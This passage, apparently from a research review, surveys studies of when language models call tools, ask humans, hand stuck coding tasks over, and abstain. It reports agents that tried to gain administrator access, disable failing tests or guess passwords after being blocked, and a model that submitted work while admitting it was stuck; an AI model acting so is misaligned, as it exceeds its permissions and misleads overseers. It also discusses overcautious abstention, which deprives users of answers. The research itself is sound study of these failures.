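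Adding this direction at layer 24 of Qwen3 8B produced a tool call on every new request of the "discuss" type, and subtracting it prevented every call on requests of the "write" type. It had less effect in long telecom-support conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting it prevented 37% of calls and adding it caused calls on 70% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied with text. A random direction of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

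The instructions for formatting a tool call created a strong tendency to make one. With the full set of instructions, the average probability of a call was 85% for neutral requests and 0.4% for requests to discuss or explore. Without the formatting instructions, it was close to zero for both, and with only the formatting instructions, it was above 99% for both. Verbs such as "discuss" activate internal features that suppress this tendency. When the researchers switched off the five strongest of these features, Qwen3 8B called a tool on 25.5% of the requests where it had previously called none. Suppression also affected whether six other models called a tool.

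These experiments show that a template and a verb can determine whether a model calls a tool, which could explain both unnecessary calls on easy sums and missing calls on hard ones. They didn't measure whether the models needed the tools.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, report weaker signals of need in tasks with many steps. Their probes identified the steps that required a tool with 75.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 50% for guessing. These probes used more interpretable features extracted from the hidden states, and probes on the hidden states themselves did better. The labels are also less suitable, because a step counted as requiring a tool if the dataset's reference solution used one, even if the model could have managed without it.

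GPT-OSS skipped 34% of the required tool calls. The probe flagged about three quarters of the skipped calls, almost the same as the 74% it detected among all required calls in the test data. So the signal was no weaker when the model failed to call a tool, as one would expect if the decision hardly depended on the signal. On a different benchmark, the models' errors were mostly unnecessary calls, and Gemma called a tool on 98.5% of the steps that required none.

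Models can use tools they said a task didn't require, or not use tools they said it required. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) had 18 models list the tools each task required and, separately, attempt the task. On 398 tasks labeled as requiring no tools, GPT-5 listed none 94% of the time but used none only 59% of the time. GPT-4o listed none 24% of the time and used none 46% of the time. On tasks that required outside data, the tools DeepSeek R1 listed overlapped with the correct ones by 99% on average, but the tools it called overlapped by only 56%.

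### Asking a person

Agents can get some information only by asking a person. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) created three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing information, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. One database task, for example, involves counting "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". The agents could question a human simulated by Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied the missing information only if a question targeted one of the gaps.

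Four frontier models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had full information, and 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The table shows the results for each of the two kinds of task.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Database: gaps resolved | Programming: full information | Programming: must ask | Programming: gaps resolved |
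| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The fall looks steeper than the failure to ask because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts.

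The GPT models seldom asked for help and mostly went ahead on false assumptions. In database tasks, 73% to 93% of their tool-use failures came from giving the right tool the wrong inputs. Gemini asked more often on database tasks, but only 36% of those questions asked about missing information. Claude came closest to detecting a need for help without acting on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

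The evidence for these patterns comes from transcripts that a language model sorted into categories, not from hidden states. Claude's written admissions of being stuck are good evidence that it detected a need for help, but the GPT models may have had an internal signal that never appeared in their reasoning.

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After 120 training tasks of one kind, it found more of the gaps in new tasks of that kind, asked a higher proportion of relevant questions, and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less.

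The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules for one domain. But a habit of always asking a few specific questions would transfer just as well, because every task in both domains contained several gaps of the same three types. Testing the model on tasks with nothing missing would help distinguish these explanations. The test sets were also small, with 30 tasks in each domain.

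### When a coding agent has seen enough to stop

Sometimes the task is clear but the agent's environment makes it impossible. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks, including six faults that only outside help could fix. For each of these six, they specified what an agent had to observe before it had enough evidence to stop. If a folder was read-only, the agent must have had an edit refused and also either checked who owned the folder or tried and failed to change its permissions. If a software package was missing, the agent must have seen both an import error and a failed attempt to install or download the package.

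Agents running on eight models nearly always collected this evidence and then kept going. In one example, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5. It went on to retry the edit, try to gain administrator access and disable the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

The agents could already end a run by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. The researchers then added a tool for handing the task to a human and told the agents to use it for persistent faults they couldn't fix.

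| Faults that required outside help | Without handover tool | With handover tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that collected sufficient evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average steps until then | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average tool calls afterwards | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that hit the limit of 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request afterwards | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The handover tool affected what agents did after finding the evidence, not how soon they found it. Its accompanying instructions may account for part of the change. Every unsafe request the researchers detected, such as guessing a password, came after the agent had sufficient evidence, but so did most steps in a typical run.

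Kimi K2.5 benefited most. The share of its runs that hit the limit fell by 73 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder 30B handed over in only 20% of runs and usually submitted unverified work instead. For this model, the researchers wrote a program that watched for telling combinations of errors and reminded the model of them. On a new set of tasks, handovers rose from 16% to 43%. The researchers removed the fault after each accepted handover, and the share of tasks the model then completed rose from 8% to 22%.

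Making it easier to stop led to a few unnecessary handovers. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over because of a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

Chen and colleagues call the pattern an "evidence-action gap", but they measured evidence from what the agents' tools returned. An agent can be told that an edit was refused and who owns a folder, yet not conclude from these facts that it is stuck. The reminder gave Qwen3-Coder no new facts, so the model may have failed to connect the ones it had, or it may have connected them and needed a prompt to act.

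### Not noticing what is missing

When agents handed over tasks blocked by a problem that produces an error message, such as a read-only folder, 99.7% of their reports fully described the problem. A missing requirement often produces no error. For example, a database query with a guessed definition of "quick" still runs and returns a number.

Agents are much worse at identifying gaps of this sort. None of the four models that Trinh and colleagues tested resolved more than 36% of the gaps in programming tasks, and GPT-5.3 Codex resolved only 14% in database tasks. Training models to act more reliably on the gaps they recognize would do little for the gaps they miss, unless the models have an internal signal of those gaps that doesn't appear in their transcripts.

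Many gaps also become visible only after the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task's description but couldn't inspect the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had full access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the description often contained both conflicting statements. A check for missing information before the agent starts would therefore miss most of what it later needs to ask about.

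Even an agent that notices a problem may not know what to ask. Depending on the model and the kind of task, 44% to 74% of the questions agents asked targeted none of the missing information. A probe that detected only that something was missing could prompt an agent to ask, but the agent would still have to work out what to ask.

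## Which part fails when trained abstention does not carry over to new tasks

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know", and this usually works on questions like those used in training. On a different task, the same model may answer nearly everything or decline far too often. Before retraining it, a developer can test whether the fault is in the model's internal signal of not knowing, the threshold for declining, or the connection between the signal and the decision to answer.

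### Four measurements on the new task

Suppose a developer trains a model to decline reading questions when the passage lacks the answer. The developer then tries it on questions about tax rules, half of which leave out a necessary detail, and it answers most of those anyway. With enough labeled tax questions, the developer could take four measurements:

1. The old probe's AUROC: train a linear probe on the reading questions, then use it unchanged on the tax questions.
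2. A new probe's AUROC: train another probe on some of the tax questions and test it on the rest.
3. The abstention rate at each level of the signal: sort the tax questions by probe score, split them into equal groups, and count how many the model declines in each group.
4. The response to a changed threshold: count again after telling the model to abstain more readily, for example by stating a higher penalty for wrong answers.

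The developer should score the probes by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, because Lavi and colleagues found that a probe may need only a new cutoff on new data. The developer should then sort the questions by one probe's scores and again by the other's, because the model might still follow the old direction on a task where that direction is no longer informative.

Changing the threshold matters most for a model that never abstains, because its abstention rate is zero at every level of the signal, whether or not the signal affects its decisions. If the stricter instruction makes it decline mainly questions that score high on the signal, it was already using the signal, but its threshold for answering was too low. If the new abstentions are spread evenly across all questions, it probably wasn't using the signal.

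Taking the same measurements before training would show whether training changed the signal itself or only what the model does with it.

### An example with invented numbers

The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers, for 1,000 tax questions, 500 of them unanswerable. In every row, the model declines about 20% of the unanswerable questions, so that figure alone couldn't distinguish the rows. The last two columns give the percentage of questions declined in each quarter of the data, from the lowest new-probe scores to the highest.

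| Diagnosis | Old probe, AUROC | New probe, AUROC | Declined, by quarter | Declined after stricter instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No signal | 0.51 | 0.53 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Signal in a direction the model doesn't use | 0.55 | 0.91 | 18, 20, 20, 22 | 47, 50, 50, 53 |
| Signal not connected to the decision | 0.88 | 0.91 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Threshold too low | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0, 0, 1, 40 | 1, 10, 75, 98 |

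If there is no signal, more abstention training could only teach the model to decline more tax questions of every kind. The developer would have to send these questions to a person or create a signal, perhaps by having the model list the details it needs before answering. Before settling on this diagnosis, the developer should check that the new probe hasn't missed the signal.

If the signal lies in a direction the model doesn't use, sorting the questions by the old probe's scores should show what it uses instead. The abstention rates might then be 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%, which would suggest that the model has learned to follow something that worked on reading questions but means little on tax questions. The natural fix is to add tax questions to the training data. This might work, since Azizian and colleagues found that one direction worked on seven datasets when the probe's training data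 included all seven.

If both probes work but the abstention rate doesn't change with either probe's score, the model has the information but isn't using it. A probe gate would work immediately. To repair the model itself, the developer would need training examples in which only the signal, and not topic or wording, predicts whether to abstain.

If the threshold is too low, the developer can change the instruction or the scoring and may not need to retrain the model. For example, if the four quarters contain 10, 60, 190 and 240 unanswerable questions, the stricter instruction raises abstention from 20% to 77% on these questions and from 1% to 15% on answerable ones.

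Real results would often be a mixture, such as a weak signal combined with a low threshold.

### What behavior alone can settle

Most studies of abstention training report only behavior. At best, they give the share *H* of questions that a model declines when it should, and the share *F* that it declines when it shouldn't. These two numbers can still separate a moved threshold from the other diagnoses. If the quantity behind the model's decision follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of question, then

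implied AUROC = Φ((*z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)) / √2)

Here *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the area to its left, and Φ converts a point back into a share. A model that declines 50% of unanswerable questions and 16% of answerable ones has an implied AUROC of 0.76. A model that declines 84% and 50% has the same implied AUROC and differs only in its threshold.

The implied AUROC can be low because the signal is missing, points in the wrong direction, or doesn't affect the decision. Telling these causes apart requires probes.

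### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks also applies to training. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts each question several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely, which favors guessing over "I don't know".

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on math by reinforcement learning and tested it on AbstentionBench. The share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 48% to 31% after training. The precision and recall they report imply that the share of answerable questions it declined also fell, from about 10% to 4%. These rates imply an AUROC of 0.81 both before and after training. The model seems to have kept its ability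 to tell the two kinds of question apart but become more likely to answer both. Kirichenko and colleagues, who built AbstentionBench, also found less abstention after training for reasoning.

An obvious correction is to give abstaining a fixed reward *r* between 0 and 1, which makes *r* the best threshold.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *UCPO*, and the result depended heavily on the model. With *r* at 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B came to abstain on nearly every math problem during training, while Qwen3 8B almost never abstained. Before training, Llama got 19% of the math test questions right and Qwen got 75%, so each model was moving roughly towards what the reward favored, though Zeng and colleagues treat both outcomes as failures of the method. They also show that training discourages abstaining on a question once more than a share *r* of the model's answers to it are right. This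 effect, which they call a bias, is the same threshold applied to one question. The more serious problem is that a model that stops attempting hard problems gets few chances to learn to solve them.

Their own method, UCPO, adjusts the reward for each question. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other. Then it sets the push towards abstaining equal to the push towards right answers multiplied by

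γ = (*W* / (*U* + *W*)) × (1 − *U*) − (*R* / (*R* + *W*)) × *U*

where *R*, *W* and *U* are the shares of attempts that are right, wrong and abstentions. When γ is negative, training discourages abstaining. If 90% of the model's answers to a question are right, γ reaches zero when the model abstains in 22% of its attempts. For a question where 50% of answers are right, the balance comes at 44%, and for 10% it comes at 72%. UCPO therefore doesn't aim for a single threshold. It aims for abstention that rises gradually as the model becomes less likely to be right.

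### Selective on one test and nearly random on another

Zeng and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice exam questions and then tested it on five multiple-choice datasets from AbstentionBench. The table shows the percentage of the questions it should have declined that it did decline.

| Test set | Why some questions have no answer | Ordinary reward | Fixed reward, 0.5 | UCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
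| GPQA-Diamond-Abstain | Missing context in science questions | 0 | 70 | 83 |
| MMLU-Math | Missing context in math questions | 0 | 83 | 86 |
| Big-Bench-Disambiguate | Unclear who or what a word refers to | 0 | 23 | 57 |
| MediQ | Too little information about a patient | 0 | 19 | 44 |
| MoralChoice | No clearly better moral choice | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Average | | 0 | 40 | 61 |

With no extra training and only a prompt inviting it to express uncertainty, the model declined to answer 13% of the time on average. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it no longer declined at all.

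The test sets behind UCPO's average differ widely in how well the model chose what to decline. For three of them, the reported percentages are consistent with tests of 266, 1,367 and 250 questions, so we can work out how many answerable questions the model also declined.

| Test set | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Implied AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Math | 86% | 17% | 0.92 |
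| MoralChoice | 33% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Big-Bench-Disambiguate | 57% | 49% | 0.56 |

On MoralChoice, the model declined only a third of the questions it should have declined, but almost none of the others. Its threshold for answering looks too low, and a prompt encouraging abstention might fix much of the problem. On Big-Bench-Disambiguate, it declined a larger share of the ambiguous questions, but it declined almost at random. Changing the threshold there would mostly trade failures to decline for unnecessary refusals, or the reverse.

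UCPO transferred better to the ambiguous questions than to the moral ones when measured only by abstention on unanswerable questions, but its implied AUROC was higher on the moral questions. Zeng and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show why the model's choices on the ambiguous questions were near random. Its hidden states may not have represented the ambiguity, or they may have represented it without affecting the model's choice to abstain. Kamiński and colleagues doubt whether different kinds of unanswerable question share a representation. That doubt is relevant here because UCPO's training rewarded abstaining on exam questions that the model often got wrong, which is a different problem from recognizing an ambiguous sentence.

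The good result on MMLU-Math is also weaker evidence of transfer because the training data came from MMLU-Redux2, a corrected version of part of the same exam collection. Some of the test questions may be altered versions of questions the model was trained on.

On tests like the training data, there is better evidence that the model abstained on questions it was likely to get wrong. Zeng and colleagues took the questions that Qwen3 8B declined after UCPO training and gave them to a version trained with the ordinary reward. That version got 46% of them right, compared with 73% of all the questions.

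### Learning to copy "I don't know"

Many developers instead teach abstention by fine-tuning a model to imitate examples where the right response is "I don't know". The model may learn which types of question get that response without using its internal signal of not knowing, as can also happen when a model is trained to say "I am unsure".

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, show that a model's behavior can change from imitating abstentions in a small share of its training examples. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ordinary instructions and replaced the responses in 2.5% of the examples with abstentions. They chose these examples by estimating how strongly each one affected abstention. The models then declined more questions that have no known answer, and the effect was larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples.

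The replacement responses didn't depend on whether the model knew the answer. One of the selected questions asked whether two pieces of music were similar, and the original response compared them. So a model can learn to abstain more without being given any information about what it knows. In several models, rewriting the examples that already encouraged abstention had a large effect early in training, but the effect later shrank. The main measure was how often a model abstained on unanswerable questions, which would also rise if the model had only become more cautious.

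Training a model to imitate a stronger model can make it too cautious, even on new data similar to its training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's reasoning for about 57,000 answerable and 23,000 unanswerable math problems, then gave it ordinary math training. On AbstentionBench, it had a higher F1 score for abstaining than a model trained with their own method, but it got only 77% of the answerable questions right, compared with 85% for the other model.

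Developers can also leave a gap by rewarding abstention for only one reason, such as a problem being unanswerable. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, saying "I don't know" earned 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned −1.

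Under these rewards, a model that doesn't know how to solve an answerable problem should guess. The training rewards abstaining based on an answerability signal and penalizes abstaining based on an error signal. If the resulting model confidently gets hard but well-posed questions wrong, it is doing what it was trained to do, so the errors don't show that the training failed to transfer.

### A better signal or a moved threshold?

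Abstain-R1 is a useful test case because two groups have measured it on several kinds of data. Liang and colleagues drew most of Abstain-Test from the same parts of AbstentionBench as their fine-tuning examples. They also tested the model on Abstain-QA, which it hadn't seen in training.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could use passages from a March 2025 version of the game's wiki. The 300 unanswerable questions concern later additions to the game, such as how many armor points copper horse armor provides. On these, a model had to acknowledge that it lacked the information. Saying that copper horse armor doesn't exist counted as a failure, because the passages couldn't establish that. Abstain-R1's training hadn't included retrieved passages.

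The table applies the formula to the rates in both papers. The original model is the one Liang and colleagues started from.

| Test and model | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Implied AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain-Test, original model | 9% | 19% | 0.38 |
| Abstain-Test, original model with five examples in the prompt | 59% | 23% | 0.75 |
| Abstain-Test, trained without the −1 penalty | 82% | 36% | 0.82 |
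| Abstain-Test, Abstain-R1 | 68% | 20% | 0.82 |
| Abstain-QA, original model | 30% | 15% | 0.64 |
| Abstain-QA, Abstain-R1 | 40% | 17% | 0.69 |
| Minecraft, original model with Abstain-R1's prompt | 76% | 24% | 0.84 |
| Minecraft, Abstain-R1 | 88% | 27% | 0.90 |

On Abstain-Test, five examples in the prompt took the original model most of the way to Abstain-R1's performance, so it must already have been able to tell many answerable and unanswerable questions apart before training. The penalty for declining answerable questions acted purely like a higher threshold for abstaining. Adding it lowered the abstention rates on both kinds of question and left the implied AUROC at 0.82. The unanswerable problems in the training data were essential, because without them the model declined only 4% of unanswerable questions, though it got 67.5% of answerable ones right, compared with Abstain-R1's 57.2%.

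Abstain-R1 improved only slightly on Abstain-QA. On SelfAware, it declined 91% of the unanswerable questions, up from 82%, but Liang and colleagues don't report how many answerable questions it declined, so the gain could come from declining more questions of both kinds. The same doubt applies to the agent that Trinh and colleagues trained to ask questions.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved models along the trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, but did not improve the trade-off itself. That would fit a change in the threshold for declining. Two other models they tested, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, provide good evidence for this. The 3B version declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36%, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Its extra caution was poorly targeted, because on the answerable questions that the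 3B version declined, the model it was fine-tuned from scored 43%, not much below its 49% on all answerable questions. Some of the caution may come from Trust-Align's training, which taught the model to rely only on retrieved documents, whereas this test also allowed answers from memory.

A moved threshold explains Abstain-R1's results less well. Much of its apparent gain on Minecraft came from its prompt, which by itself raised the original model's correct abstentions from 36% to 76%. With the prompt held fixed, training raised correct abstentions by 12 points and lowered attempts by less than 3 points, a smaller drop than a threshold change alone would have caused.

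These conclusions are compatible because Thakur and colleagues defined the trade-off by comparing different systems and, as they point out, didn't vary the threshold within one. A small model can get better at choosing which questions to decline and still only match what other models already do. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, declined as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 and attempted more of the answerable ones. Both papers measured behavior, so it's unknown whether Abstain-R1 has a stronger internal signal than the original model or makes better use of the same one.

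### Training on the model's own uncertainty

If abstention fails because the model ignores its signal, a direct repair is to take the training labels from the signal. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, did this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The usual method, R-Tuning, labels a question "known" if the model answers it correctly, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. An and colleagues instead:

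1. graded the model's answers to 10,000 trivia questions and trained a linear probe to predict the grades from the last layer's hidden states
2. ran the probe on other trivia questions and kept the quarter that lay farthest from its dividing surface
3. fine-tuned the model to answer the kept questions that the probe classed as known and to say "I don't know" to the rest

The probe was tested on the hidden state at the end of the question and, separately, after the model's answer. Its AUROC was below 0.6 near the dividing surface, so many of the discarded questions had unreliable labels.

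The fine-tuned models did somewhat better than R-Tuning on other factual datasets. Each model's score combined its F1 for answering with its F1 for abstaining. With the hidden state at the end of the question, Llama's score rose from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions and from 63.5 to 68.3 on SciQ, a set of science questions.

Another test changed the task more, from recalling facts to reading supplied passages that contained the answers. It checked whether the fine-tuned model declined the questions that the original model had got wrong. The shares below are calculated from the accuracy, error and F1 figures in the paper.

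| Source of the training labels | Declined, original was wrong | Declined, original was right | Implied AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness (R-Tuning) | 51% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 62% | 30% | 0.72 |
| Probe after the answer | 68% | 22% | 0.81 |

Only the probe that read the hidden state after the answer led to better choices. With the other probe, the model declined more questions of both kinds and separated them no better than R-Tuning did.

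The mix of training examples also acted as a threshold for answering. When An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and raised the share with real answers, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A developer who sees too little abstention on a new task might therefore only need to change the mix.

This study comes closest to following a signal through training, because its labels come from the hidden states of the model being trained. But the main experiments don't probe the fine-tuned models on the new datasets. Training may have linked abstention to the direction the probe found, or it may have taught the model to recognize obscure trivia, which would also help on Natural Questions. Comparing abstention rates at each level of the old and new probes' scores would help distinguish these explanations.

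Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train a model to generate its own evidence of whether it knows an answer. The model answers a question, asks itself a related question and answers that, then answers the original again. If its two answers to the original disagree, it abstains. The training leaves wrong answers out of the text that the model learns to reproduce, so that it learns to check its answers without learning to repeat the wrong ones. This could help even if the hidden states carry no usable signal before the first answer, because the disagreement gives the model a new signal in the text.

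Altinisik and colleagues compared self-checking with refusal training, which teaches models to decline questions they had got wrong. On trivia, refusal training reduced Qwen2.5 3B's wrong answers from 40.5% of questions to 5.7%, but also its right answers from 55.5% to 33.5%. Self-checking left 13.7% wrong and 50.0% right. Much of that difference comes from how readily each method abstains, since the implied AUROC is about 0.83 for refusal training and 0.85 for self-checking. For Gemma 2 9B the figures are 0.84 and 0.88, which is clearer evidence that self-checking is better at choosing when to abstain. They also report that self-checking generalizes to other datasets after training on trivia alone.

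### Learning to judge reasoning

Before the usual math training, Li and colleagues' own method has models compare two solutions to the same problem and decide which is more trustworthy. A larger model supplied about 70,000 such judgments. The method contains no examples of abstention, but the researchers expected a model that can recognize bad reasoning to notice it in its own work, and so to abstain more appropriately even outside math.

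The table shows results for their 14-billion-parameter model on AbstentionBench, with and without a prompt that explicitly asks it to abstain. The rates for answerable questions are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Training | Prompt | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Implied AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Normal | 45% | 3% | 0.89 |
| Ordinary | Asks for abstention | 50% | 4% | 0.90 |
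| With comparisons | Normal | 52% | 4% | 0.90 |
| With comparisons | Asks for abstention | 62% | 7% | 0.90 |

The comparisons and the prompt both made the model abstain more, but neither noticeably changed how well it separated the questions, as would happen if its threshold for abstaining had moved. The result is still useful because the model's average math accuracy also rose, from 67.2% to 69.4%. The comparisons also reduced the harm that later reinforcement learning did to abstention. In Llama 3.2 3B, the math stage cut the F1 score for abstaining by 14.9 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 4.9 points after training with comparisons.

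Li and colleagues argue that teaching abstention directly by reinforcement learning makes the behavior depend on the prompt. Their results for 4-billion-parameter models fit this claim. Removing the request for abstention lowered the F1 score by 12.6 points after direct training and by 7.6 after training on the comparisons. The advantage of the comparisons disappeared at 14 billion parameters, where the losses were 5.7 points after direct training and 7.0 after the comparisons.

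They also tested the 4-billion-parameter models on 458 questions with several retrieved sources each. When the sources disagreed without a consensus, the right response was to abstain. The model trained with comparisons abstained in 35% of attempts, compared with 32% after ordinary training and 42% for the base model. When the sources agreed, the comparison-trained model answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the base model. Its overall score was the highest of the six models tested, but the gain came from better answers rather than more abstention.

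Each model attempted every question eight times. The model trained with comparisons abstained at least once on 68% of the questions without a consensus. If it had abstained at random on 35% of attempts, the figure would have been about 97%. So it tended to decline some of these questions repeatedly and never declined about a third. A threshold that is slightly too low could explain the questions it declined only sometimes. The test recorded only replies, so it would take a probe to find out whether the model represented the conflict internally at all on the questions it never declined.
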